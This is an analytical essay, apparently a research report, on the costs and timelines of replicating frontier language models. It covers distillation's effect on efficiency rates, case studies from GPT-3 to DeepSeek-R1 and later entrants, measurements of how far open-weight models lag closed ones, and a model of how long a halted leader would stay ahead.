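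Distillation can also make a yearly rate look higher than it is. Suppose that methods alone give a rate of g, that distillation saves a factor of d once, and that a researcher compares the first model, which had no teacher, with a distilled one T years later. The measured rate is then

g × d^(1/T).

If g and d are both 3, a researcher who compares models two years apart finds a yearly fall of about 5-fold. The yearly fall is 9-fold if the models are one year apart and 27-fold if they are six months apart, even though methods improve at the same pace in all three cases. Several of MIRI's lines cover less than nine months, so a one-off saving could account for much of the gap between its figures and the older 3-fold estimate.

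Some evidence suggests that distillation isn't the main reason. When Ho and colleagues put distilled models back into their data, their central estimate fell slightly, from sixfold to about fivefold. But they added another family of models to the calculation of k at the same time. The first estimate may also have included some distilled models already, because developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

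How much the double counting matters depends on which costs it affects. With the invented figures from the cost identity ($80 million for exploration, $20 million for the final run), a follower that waits a year and skips half the exploration pays $46.7 million if g is 3 and $41 million if g is 20. Wrongly dividing the final run by another three for distillation would lower the $41 million by only $0.7 million. But if someone assumes that experiments also get cheaper by a factor of 20, the whole $60 million bill falls to $3 million, and the extra division lowers it to $1 million. Most of the very low figures this arithmetic can produce depend on applying g, a rate measured on training runs, to exploration as well.

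An estimate should include the saving from distillation in the yearly rate or count it separately, but not both. For a follower that distils freely and hires from its competitors, a rate of 10 to 20 times a year is reasonable, with no separate saving added. A rate of three to six times fits better for a follower that can't or won't distil, such as ByteDance if the report of its ban is accurate. The lower rate is also the right starting point when distillation is counted separately. For example, if better methods cut the compute for a final run threefold each year and distillation gives a one-off threefold saving, the compute falls ninefold in the first year and threefold in each year after that.

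## What replication took in practice

The yearly rates describe what a follower could save by waiting, but what followers actually paid is harder to find out, because most developers publish only the cost of the final training run, or nothing. The best-documented case is GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in May 2020. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but did not release the weights, so anyone who wanted their own version had to train a similar model themselves.

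### GPT-3, 2020–2022

Ben Cottier traced what happened next in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022. He compared the date, training compute, cost, team size and performance of nine models, including GPT-3. Most of the numbers are his estimates, and he also corresponded with people who had worked on some of the models. He counted a model as a replication only if its developer had trained it from scratch with GPT-3's design and it scored within 2% of GPT-3 on the same tests.

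DeepMind was the first to do better than GPT-3, with a model called Gopher that it finished in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. DeepMind didn't publish its paper on Gopher until December 2021, and Cottier estimates that it held the paper back for about nine months. Meta took longer to produce a deliberate copy of GPT-3. It published OPT-175B in May 2022, about 23 months after GPT-3, and let researchers apply to download the weights.

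| | GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of the project | 92 days | 78 days |

The ranges are 90% intervals. On the central estimates, Meta's compute bill was about an eighth of OpenAI's. Cottier attributes most of the fall to better chips. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI had used. Google's cloud service charged about the same for the two chips in 2022.

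Better training methods contributed little to OPT, because Meta copied GPT-3's size. DeepMind's rule for balancing model size against training text appeared in March 2022, too late for Meta to use. Cottier calculates that a developer following that rule could reach GPT-3's loss with 15 billion parameters and about 1.2 trillion tokens, using a third of the original training compute. Meta therefore spent roughly three times as much on its final run as a developer starting a few months later would have needed to.

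The estimates can also be used to guess s, the share of the leader's exploration that Meta skipped. Outside the final run, OpenAI spent about $37 million and Meta about $4.3 million. But Meta could run its trials on the newer chips too. If trials became cheaper at the same rate as the final run, repeating all of OpenAI's would have cost Meta $5.2 million, so Meta skipped only about 18% of them. This figure is very uncertain. If OpenAI's total was $130 million, at the top of Cottier's range, Meta skipped about 74%. If it was $15 million, Meta did more exploration than OpenAI had.

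Meta's project to build the model took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and Meta published the paper about four months after training ended. It apparently hadn't started the project during the first 16 or so of the 23 months. A release date is therefore a poor measure of how long a capable company takes to replicate a model once it decides to try.

Cottier concluded that access to compute held followers back most. For an average project of this kind, he estimated that salaries cost $1.7 million and total compute 16 times as much, or 94% of the two combined (90% range 75% to 99%). He left out benefits and recruiting costs. The later study by Cottier and colleagues, which counted equity as part of pay, put staff costs much higher. Collecting the raw training text cost comparatively little, about $660,000.

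The second obstacle was expertise. Cottier thought a core team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters. Experience also affects the compute bill, which he represented with a simple model. For a copy of GPT-3 on A100 chips, it comes to

total compute cost = $0.82 million × K × D ÷ U.

K is total compute divided by the compute in the final run, D is the fraction of the cloud list price that the developer pays, and U is utilisation. GPT-3's operations would cost $0.82 million at list price on chips running at full speed. A top laboratory that owned its chips might have a K of 2, a D of 0.3 and a U of 0.5, and pay about $1 million. Four people with two years of combined experience might have a K of 5, a D of 0.63 and a U of 0.3, and pay $8.6 million for the same model.

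Cottier remarked that a K of 2 seems to require knowing almost exactly how to succeed on the first attempt. He estimated that K was about 3.5 for Meta and about 4 for OpenAI, so even Meta, a rich company with a published design to copy, made many trial runs.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers, but Cottier thought they had lacked the conviction that larger language models would be so useful. He guessed that news of GPT-3 brought their work forward by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that the company was already scaling up its language models but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Google, which Cottier thought had paid less attention to scaling, took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with its PaLM model.

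Smaller organisations needed help. Cottier found 13 models of GPT-3's class by September 2022, and was 85% confident that all of them came from AI companies with more than $10 million, sometimes working with universities or government bodies. Hugging Face, for example, led the project behind BLOOM, an open-weight model, and French research agencies paid about €3 million for its computing. Meta and the BLOOM team both built on Megatron-LM, free software that Nvidia had released for training large models across thousands of chips, so they did not have to write the most difficult engineering code themselves.

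Cottier identified only one explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3 besides Meta's. It was by EleutherAI, an independent collective of researchers using donated computing. In February 2022 EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters, trained with less than a third of GPT-3's compute, and Cottier recorded the replication as unsuccessful. A commenter on his study objected that EleutherAI could have replicated GPT-3 but chose not to.

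If the objection is right, EleutherAI's case is weaker evidence that small groups were unable to replicate GPT-3. But it is hard to tell whether EleutherAI chose to stop at 20 billion parameters or had to, because it relied on others for chips. Google's free computing programme had not been enough for a model of GPT-3's size, and EleutherAI moved to the 20-billion-parameter model after the cloud company CoreWeave offered its own chips for free. Stopping at that size may also have been sensible, since under DeepMind's rule a 15-billion-parameter model trained on enough text would have matched GPT-3.

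### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1, 2024–2025

Meta had a detailed paper on GPT-3 to work from, but developers that wanted to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had much less. When OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length. It also published charts in which scores rose steadily with more training and more time to think. Competitors could see from the charts that the approach worked and that more compute would improve it.

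DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November. Alibaba followed within days and Google in December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and a paper on its method, four months after the o1 preview and about six weeks after OpenAI released the full o1.

DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1, seven months before OpenAI unveiled o1 in September. It also had a strong new base model, V3. The four months therefore measure how quickly an experienced developer could finish work it was already well placed to do.

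Guo and colleagues describe two models built on V3. For R1-Zero, they skipped the usual worked examples and had the base model attempt mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. They rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right place. Its score on the AIME mathematics problems rose from about 16% to over 70%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

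To fix this, they fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand readable solutions and applied reinforcement learning again. They used the resulting model to write the roughly 800,000 examples that they also used to train R1's distilled versions. They then fine-tuned the original V3 base model on those examples and applied another round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1, and about four points below o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

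DeepSeek's two papers together account for the following compute, all on H800 chips and all priced at $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: generating examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
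| R1: remaining training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The famous figure of under $6 million covers only DeepSeek-V3's successful final training run, which cost $5.576 million at chip rental prices. It leaves out earlier research and ablations, salaries, buying a cluster of 2,048 chips, and DeepSeek's earlier models. Training the model to reason added about 5% to the $5.576 million.

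DeepSeek has not disclosed its total research spending. If final training runs took the same share of its research compute as they did at MiniMax, the total for V3 and R1 would be about $26 million. With Z.ai's share it would be $48 million, and with OpenAI's, $61 million. These are rough guesses, because DeepSeek may have been unusually efficient and some of its research also served later models. But developing R1 probably cost tens of millions of dollars, even before salaries.

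It is hard to establish whether DeepSeek paid less for R1 than OpenAI paid for o1, despite the headlines of early 2025. Epoch AI judges that followers sometimes matched o1 with several times less training compute, but OpenAI has never published o1's size or compute, so any such ratio depends on an outsider's guess. Estimates can be well off even for an open model. Before DeepSeek disclosed R1's chip-hours, Epoch AI had estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, over three times the cost DeepSeek later reported. A similar overestimate for o1 could account for most of a severalfold saving.

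DeepSeek also matched a model, o1, that OpenAI had already surpassed. In December 2024, a month before R1 came out, OpenAI announced o3, which did much better than o1 on difficult mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI didn't release o3 until April 2025, so for about three months R1 was close to the best reasoning model the public could use, although OpenAI had a stronger one internally.

### Late entrants with large budgets, 2023–2026

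DeepSeek tried to do more with limited computing power. Other followers had far more money and tried to match the best current models rather than match an older one cheaply.

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers and engineers, several of them from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. The company released its first Grok model that November. In xAI's own tests, the model was slightly better than GPT-3.5, then about a year old, and well behind GPT-4. A new team with experienced staff thus needed about eight months to reach the previous year's level.

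xAI then bought computing on an enormous scale. It released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July. ChainCatcher, in a copy of the prospectus that SpaceX published after buying xAI, gives the company's view that Grok reached the frontier within two years of its first model.

Grok 4 came out 20 months after the first Grok and a month before GPT-5. In Ho and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with a fifth of the training compute. xAI therefore caught up by using more compute than OpenAI, whereas people who say that the second model is easier usually mean that it takes less.

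The company's accounts don't isolate the cost of Grok. The prospectus reports a single AI segment, which includes X (formerly Twitter) and data centres that xAI can use for several purposes. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) gives most of the segment's figures.

| SpaceX's AI segment | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | $1.56 billion | $6.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
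| Capital spending | – | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion |

Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* gives the loss for early 2026 and shows that AI accounted for more than three-quarters of SpaceX's capital spending in that quarter. SpaceX says in the prospectus that owning the computing infrastructure lets it train models "at lower cost and higher velocity". The accounts don't isolate training costs, so outsiders can't check whether the cost is lower.

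Much of the money also went into data centres, which keep their value if Grok falls behind. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for computing capacity. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* treats this as evidence that the data centres are a business of their own, and describes the capacity as dormant before the deal. If xAI had more chips than it could use, something other than compute was limiting Grok by then. One possibility is a loss of staff, since half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026.

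SpaceX bought xAI that month and now runs it as SpaceXAI, which has since tried to add programming expertise. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reported that the company trained its July model with Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool. By August it had also bought Cursor. Hall (2026) noted on 9to5Mac that, by the company's own comparison, its new Grok 4.6 was as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Grok 4.7 followed in September, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since.

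Meta, by contrast, had already copied GPT-3 and become the leading American developer of open-weight models with Llama, and it owned one of the largest collections of AI chips in the world. Yet Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers, and Meta postponed the largest version, Behemoth. Experience with earlier models evidently doesn't guarantee success with a more ambitious one.

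Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by spending heavily on a new laboratory. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the laboratory. That summer Meta also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, offering some of them pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars or more. Few companies could have assembled such a group so quickly.

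The new laboratory released its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October 2026, 18 months after Llama 4. Meta claimed the best results yet on some tasks in which a model works as an agent, using software to carry out a job. In November, more than a year after the hiring campaign, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the standard model, Muse Wonder, 44 points on its index of general ability, compared with 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Muse Wonder Full may score higher. Meta had hired the researchers in one summer, but they still needed time to build their tools, run their experiments and learn to work together.

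Amazon had similar resources but a weaker record. It has sold its own Nova models since December 2024 but has been phasing out much of that range to concentrate on a single frontier project. The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Peter DeSantis, who oversees the company's models and chips, admitted its models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work. The same article puts Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $33 billion, so the company had a stake in one of the leaders while it tried to catch up.

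On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token. Gillin (2026) reports in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* that Amazon built it from scratch. DeSantis said that Ergo was close to the newest closed models and "ahead of the best models from just a few months ago".

Amazon (2026) published enough scores to check both parts of that statement. The table compares Ergo with the better of two closed models from the previous generation (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) and the best of three current ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2).

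| Test | Previous closed generation | Ergo | Current closed generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (private software tasks from Amazon) | 55.3 | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (private, very long tasks) | 7.3 | 20.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSWE (public software tasks) | 69.2 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20.8 | 46.2 | 65.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.2 | 31.5 | 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 9.0 | 21.3 | 70.2 |

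Ergo beats the previous generation on all six. It is close to the current generation only on DeepSWE, where it scores higher than Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 leads by 20 points on the private software tasks, which Amazon kept out of the training data. Those tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, so they are unlikely to put Ergo at an unfair disadvantage. Opus 5.5's lead is larger still on very long tasks, where a model has to recover from its own mistakes.

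Amazon hasn't published what Ergo cost, how much compute it used or how many people built it. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the company forecast $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, but that covers warehouses and cloud data centres as well as AI. The pretraining run alone may have been cheap. If Amazon trained Ergo on 20 trillion tokens, a figure invented for illustration, the run took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would cost about $15 million at the chip price and 25% utilisation used earlier, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the forecast.

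Something other than money evidently kept Amazon from building such a model two years earlier. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". That may be enough for Amazon, since it can sell computing to customers who run Ergo and already offers them other companies' models.

Inflection AI had no such business to support it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, and it raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. In March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5, which it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Twelve days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan, and most of their staff soon followed. Inflection turned to selling AI tools to businesses, and later that year its new chief executive said it was no longer trying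 to compete at the frontier.

Inflection said it had nearly matched a year-old OpenAI model with well under half the training compute. But this didn't bring in enough paying users to fund a successor, which would have had to compete with OpenAI's next release.

Suleyman went on to run Microsoft's AI division. In June 2026 it published a technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, a model with about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 35 billion at a time (Microsoft AI, 2026). The company says it trained the model from scratch, without distilling anyone else's. The model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME problems and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and Microsoft ranks it among the strongest models of its size in reasoning and programming.

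MAI-Thinking-1 adds to the limited evidence on followers that don't use distillation. It suggests that a rich company can build a respectable reasoning model that way, though Microsoft's claim concerns models of similar size, not frontier models. Microsoft also had contractual rights to much of OpenAI's technology, so it had access to a leader's know-how even without distillation.

### Lower costs and older targets

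| Second builder | Did it pay less? | What did it match? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, OPT-175B | Yes, about an eighth of OpenAI's compute bill | GPT-3, after two years, when DeepMind and Google already had better models |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Probably, but OpenAI hasn't published o1's cost | o1, after four months, when OpenAI had already announced o3 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Apparently not, since GPT-5 needed a fifth of the training compute | The best models of mid-2025 |
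| Meta, Muse Wonder | Unknown | Behind the current leader on a general index |
| Amazon, Ergo | Unknown | The previous generation of closed models |

Meta made the clearest saving when it replicated GPT-3, mostly by waiting for better chips. DeepSeek waited only a few months, so waiting can explain little of whatever it saved. Any saving more likely came from its own earlier research and an efficient design, neither of which a newcomer would have had.

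xAI is the only company in the table that drew level with the newest models of its time. Such a follower saves almost nothing by waiting, and xAI also lacked some of the efficiency that OpenAI had built up. With enough chips it could make up for this, and for about a month in the summer of 2025 it had a model that OpenAI's released models didn't clearly beat.

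## How far followers trail, and why the gap persists

Most followers, unlike xAI in 2025, stay some months behind the best public models. Researchers usually measure this gap by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. This roughly compares followers with leaders, because the strongest closed models come from American companies with a great deal of compute, while the strongest open-weight models mostly come from Chinese companies with much less. But it misses followers that keep their weights private, as Meta did with Muse Spark in April 2026.

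### How researchers measure the lag

The simplest method is to count back from a model's release date. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight release, he counted back from the day the weights became public to the first day a closed model that scored at least as high was publicly available. The gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Flagship open-weight models were thus about two to six months behind at release.

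Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. The Kimi model was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag of the best open-weight model grows by a day every day until a better one comes out, so the lag on release day is shorter than the average over time. If a developer released a model every 90 days, and each was 60 days behind on release, the lag would climb from 60 days to 150 before each new model and average 105.

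Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading models, on average, from January to May 2026. It used its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent leading model that wasn't significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

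The four-month lag depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI resampled the test scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model's score to be higher outright, the lag would have been six months. The six-month figure fits better with the average gap of 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months.

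Other groups test particular skills, especially hacking, because governments want to know when anyone will be able to download a dangerous ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its estimate in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

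AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks. One attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few networks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

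The narrowing may not last. Both Claude models in these comparisons came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. GLM-5.2 had not matched those jumps. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its own hacking index, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a very different task, working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

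### Tests that flatter followers

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On nine tests, two of them private, the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI (2026) compared this result with DeepSeek's own published scores, which put V4 Pro level with models only two months old.

One likely reason for the difference is that developers tune their models to public tests. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may be too low for this reason, since open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. A few scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) show how much the choice of test matters.

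| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser's software) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

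Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, the model scored significantly below even Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5.2, a model six months older.

PortBench differs from the science and mathematics tests in difficulty as well as secrecy. All three models score above 90% on those tests, which leaves a stronger model little room to show its advantage. ExploitBench is public but much harder, and GLM-5.2 scored only about half as high as GPT-5.5 on it. Part of the gap on PortBench may therefore come from its difficulty rather than from tuning. Differences in difficulty also affect comparisons over long periods. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that measuring all past models with a single set of benchmarks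 is a mistake.

A model can also lead on one skill and trail on another. In July 2026, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) in tests by the company Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took that result as a sign that the American lead had gone. But the British and American institutes found the same model significantly weaker than the newest leading models on hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Raschka's 95 days for Kimi K3 is an average over skills like these. It also depends on which release date is used, because Moonshot offered the model online on 16 July but planned to release the weights on 27 July.

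### A more crowded frontier

Arena's ratings come from people who compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A model rated 100 points higher than another wins about 64% of their contests. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) used these ratings in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* to study how developers catch up. Their data cover 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026, and they looked at eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

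Each time a developer released a new model, they compared its improvement in a category with how far the developer had trailed the best rival there. In simplified form, they estimated

improvement = β × gap to the best rival + adjustments.

A gap 10 points larger went with about 4.8 points more improvement in the next model (β = 0.48), after adjusting for each developer's usual rate of improvement in a category and for general progress in that category in the same quarter. The relation was clearly positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test.

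Chance could produce a similar pattern. If a model's rating is low by chance, the model seems to lag and its successor seems to improve a lot, even if the developer has learned nothing. Raman and colleagues checked for this and found that noise alone didn't explain the result. They also found that the relation was strongest among weaker models. This fits the idea that a developer far behind has more to copy, but they didn't test where the improvements came from.

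The ratings have also moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one fell by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the gaps didn't narrow only because leading companies each released more models.

The gap in ratings can shrink while the lag in months stays the same. As models improve, voters may find it harder to tell apart two good answers to an everyday question, which brings the ratings closer together. Long, difficult tasks, such as attacks on AISI's networks, separate models better. The crowding that Raman and colleagues found is therefore better evidence that many developers can now satisfy ordinary users than that they have nearly caught the leader.

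### Models that leaders keep to themselves

All these measurements compare released models, so they miss any lead that a company holds in private. If each developer finishes a model some time before releasing it, then

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Suppose a follower releases a model three months after the leader released an equally capable one. If the leader waited four months after finishing its model to release it, and the follower waited one, the follower finished its model six months after the leader.

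Leading developers now have more reason to delay releasing their models. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The delay ended when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but until then, comparisons of public models understated OpenAI's lead.

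Labs don't release every model they build. That same month, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that did noticeably better than its other models on many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions it hadn't intended to release. The improvement was smaller than the earlier jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so Model 2 is evidence of a hidden lead, though not an enormous one.

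Followers hold models back too, and outsiders can rarely date either side's delays. But a follower under pressure to win users has less reason to wait, and it can't distil a leader's model that hasn't been released. The true lag is therefore probably longer than the public figures, though nobody outside the companies can calculate by how much.

### What a tenfold gap in compute does

Although later models are much cheaper to build, Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that followers probably can't close the gap, because they have much less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

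A follower can make up for this by using its compute more efficiently, but only if the leader doesn't become more efficient in the same way. Epoch AI therefore asks of each possible advantage whether it helps followers much more than leaders. What matters is

effective gap = (leader's compute × leader's efficiency) ÷ (follower's compute × follower's efficiency).

If distillation makes only the follower three times as efficient, a tenfold gap falls to about 3.3.

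Epoch AI applies this test to three ways of catching up. Inventing better methods may well favour the leader, copying methods helps followers only somewhat more than leaders, and distillation passes the test most clearly.

The effective gap also suggests how many months behind a follower should be. If the leader's effective compute (its compute multiplied by its efficiency) grows by a factor of h each year, a follower that turns effective compute into ability equally well trails by

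lag in months = 12 × ln(effective gap) ÷ ln h.

Suppose the leader doubles its training compute every year, an invented rate, while its methods become six times as efficient each year, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Its effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the compute and the same methods would be about 11 months behind. If distillation cut the compute it needed to a third, it would be just under six months behind, close to the lags that researchers have measured. The lag would stay at that level as long as the leader kept growing at the same rate and kept 3.3 times the follower's effective compute.

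Some of Epoch AI's data on released models are consistent with this. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5. It scored 148.2 on the ECI, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5, and used about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute. Meta, which has far more chips than Moonshot, came closer to the leaders. Its Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. These are only two models, though, and Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative.

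The best counterexample is DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took about ten times as much training compute. If so, DeepSeek overcame most of that disadvantage within months. Epoch AI accepts that another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could allow this again. Such a breakthrough gives every developer a large, quick gain, and for a while their ranking may depend more on how well they adopt it than on how many chips they have.

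Epoch AI's argument is about total compute budgets, but good data exist only for some companies and some final training runs. Epoch AI thinks the overall compute gap has stayed roughly constant and that this has kept the lag constant, but it calls this a weak guess. It also treats efficiency as multiplying all of a developer's compute equally. In practice, distillation can save a follower far more compute on a narrow skill than on general ability, which is one reason a follower can lead in website building but trail in hacking.

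### How long a halted leader would stay ahead

One way to separate a follower's own progress from what it borrows is to ask what would happen if the leader stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built a model of this as part of a study of whether two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. In its simplest form, the follower's progress each month is

a + δ × G,

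where a is the progress from the follower's own research, G is its distance behind the leader, and δ is the fraction of that distance it closes each month by picking up the leader's knowledge. Gan calls this second part diffusion. It is larger when the gap is wide, because the leader then knows more that the follower could use.

Suppose the leader advances one unit a month and the follower stays six units behind, a calendar lag of six months. Gan's main scenario assumes that the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. In this simple version, both numbers can be right only if the follower gains about 0.20 units a month from its own research and δ is about 13%. Diffusion then supplies the remaining 0.80 or so units a month, which is about 13% of the six-unit gap. The table shows what happens after the leader stops.

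| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Monthly progress from own research | Monthly progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

At its original speed, the follower would have covered the six units in six months. But the leader is no longer producing anything new to copy, and each month the follower has less left to learn from what already exists. By the sixth month it is moving at less than half its original speed, and it finishes almost entirely on its own research. In general, the catch-up time is

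ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ.

The same equation explains why copying needn't close the gap while the leader is still moving. If the leader advances v units a month, the gap settles where the follower's total progress equals v, which is at

G = (v − a) ÷ δ.

With the numbers above, the gap comes to (1 − 0.20) ÷ 0.133, or six units. It settles there because a follower learns less from the leader as the gap shrinks, so the follower would fall back from a smaller gap and gain ground from a larger one. A follower that absorbed the leader's knowledge twice as fast would trail by three units. To close the gap completely, its own research would have to be as fast as the leader's.

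Gan's full model also assumes that compute keeps growing and that better AI speeds up research. In this model, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. Nobody has measured the 81%; Gan calculated it as the share needed to produce both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, which come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the catch-up time were still 12 months, the simple version would put the share at 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

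Gan's scenario is also hypothetical. It begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, and compute then doubles every six months. Raman and colleagues found more improvement where developers lagged further, which gives some support to the idea that a follower learns in proportion to the gap. But their 0.48 refers to voters' ratings from one release to the next, so it can't be used as Gan's monthly δ.

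Gan also varied how much the follower relied on the leader, always starting from a lag of six months.

| Initial progress from diffusion | Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Months to reach the halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 |
| None | 71% | 6.0 |
| None | 100% (equal compute) | 4.4 |

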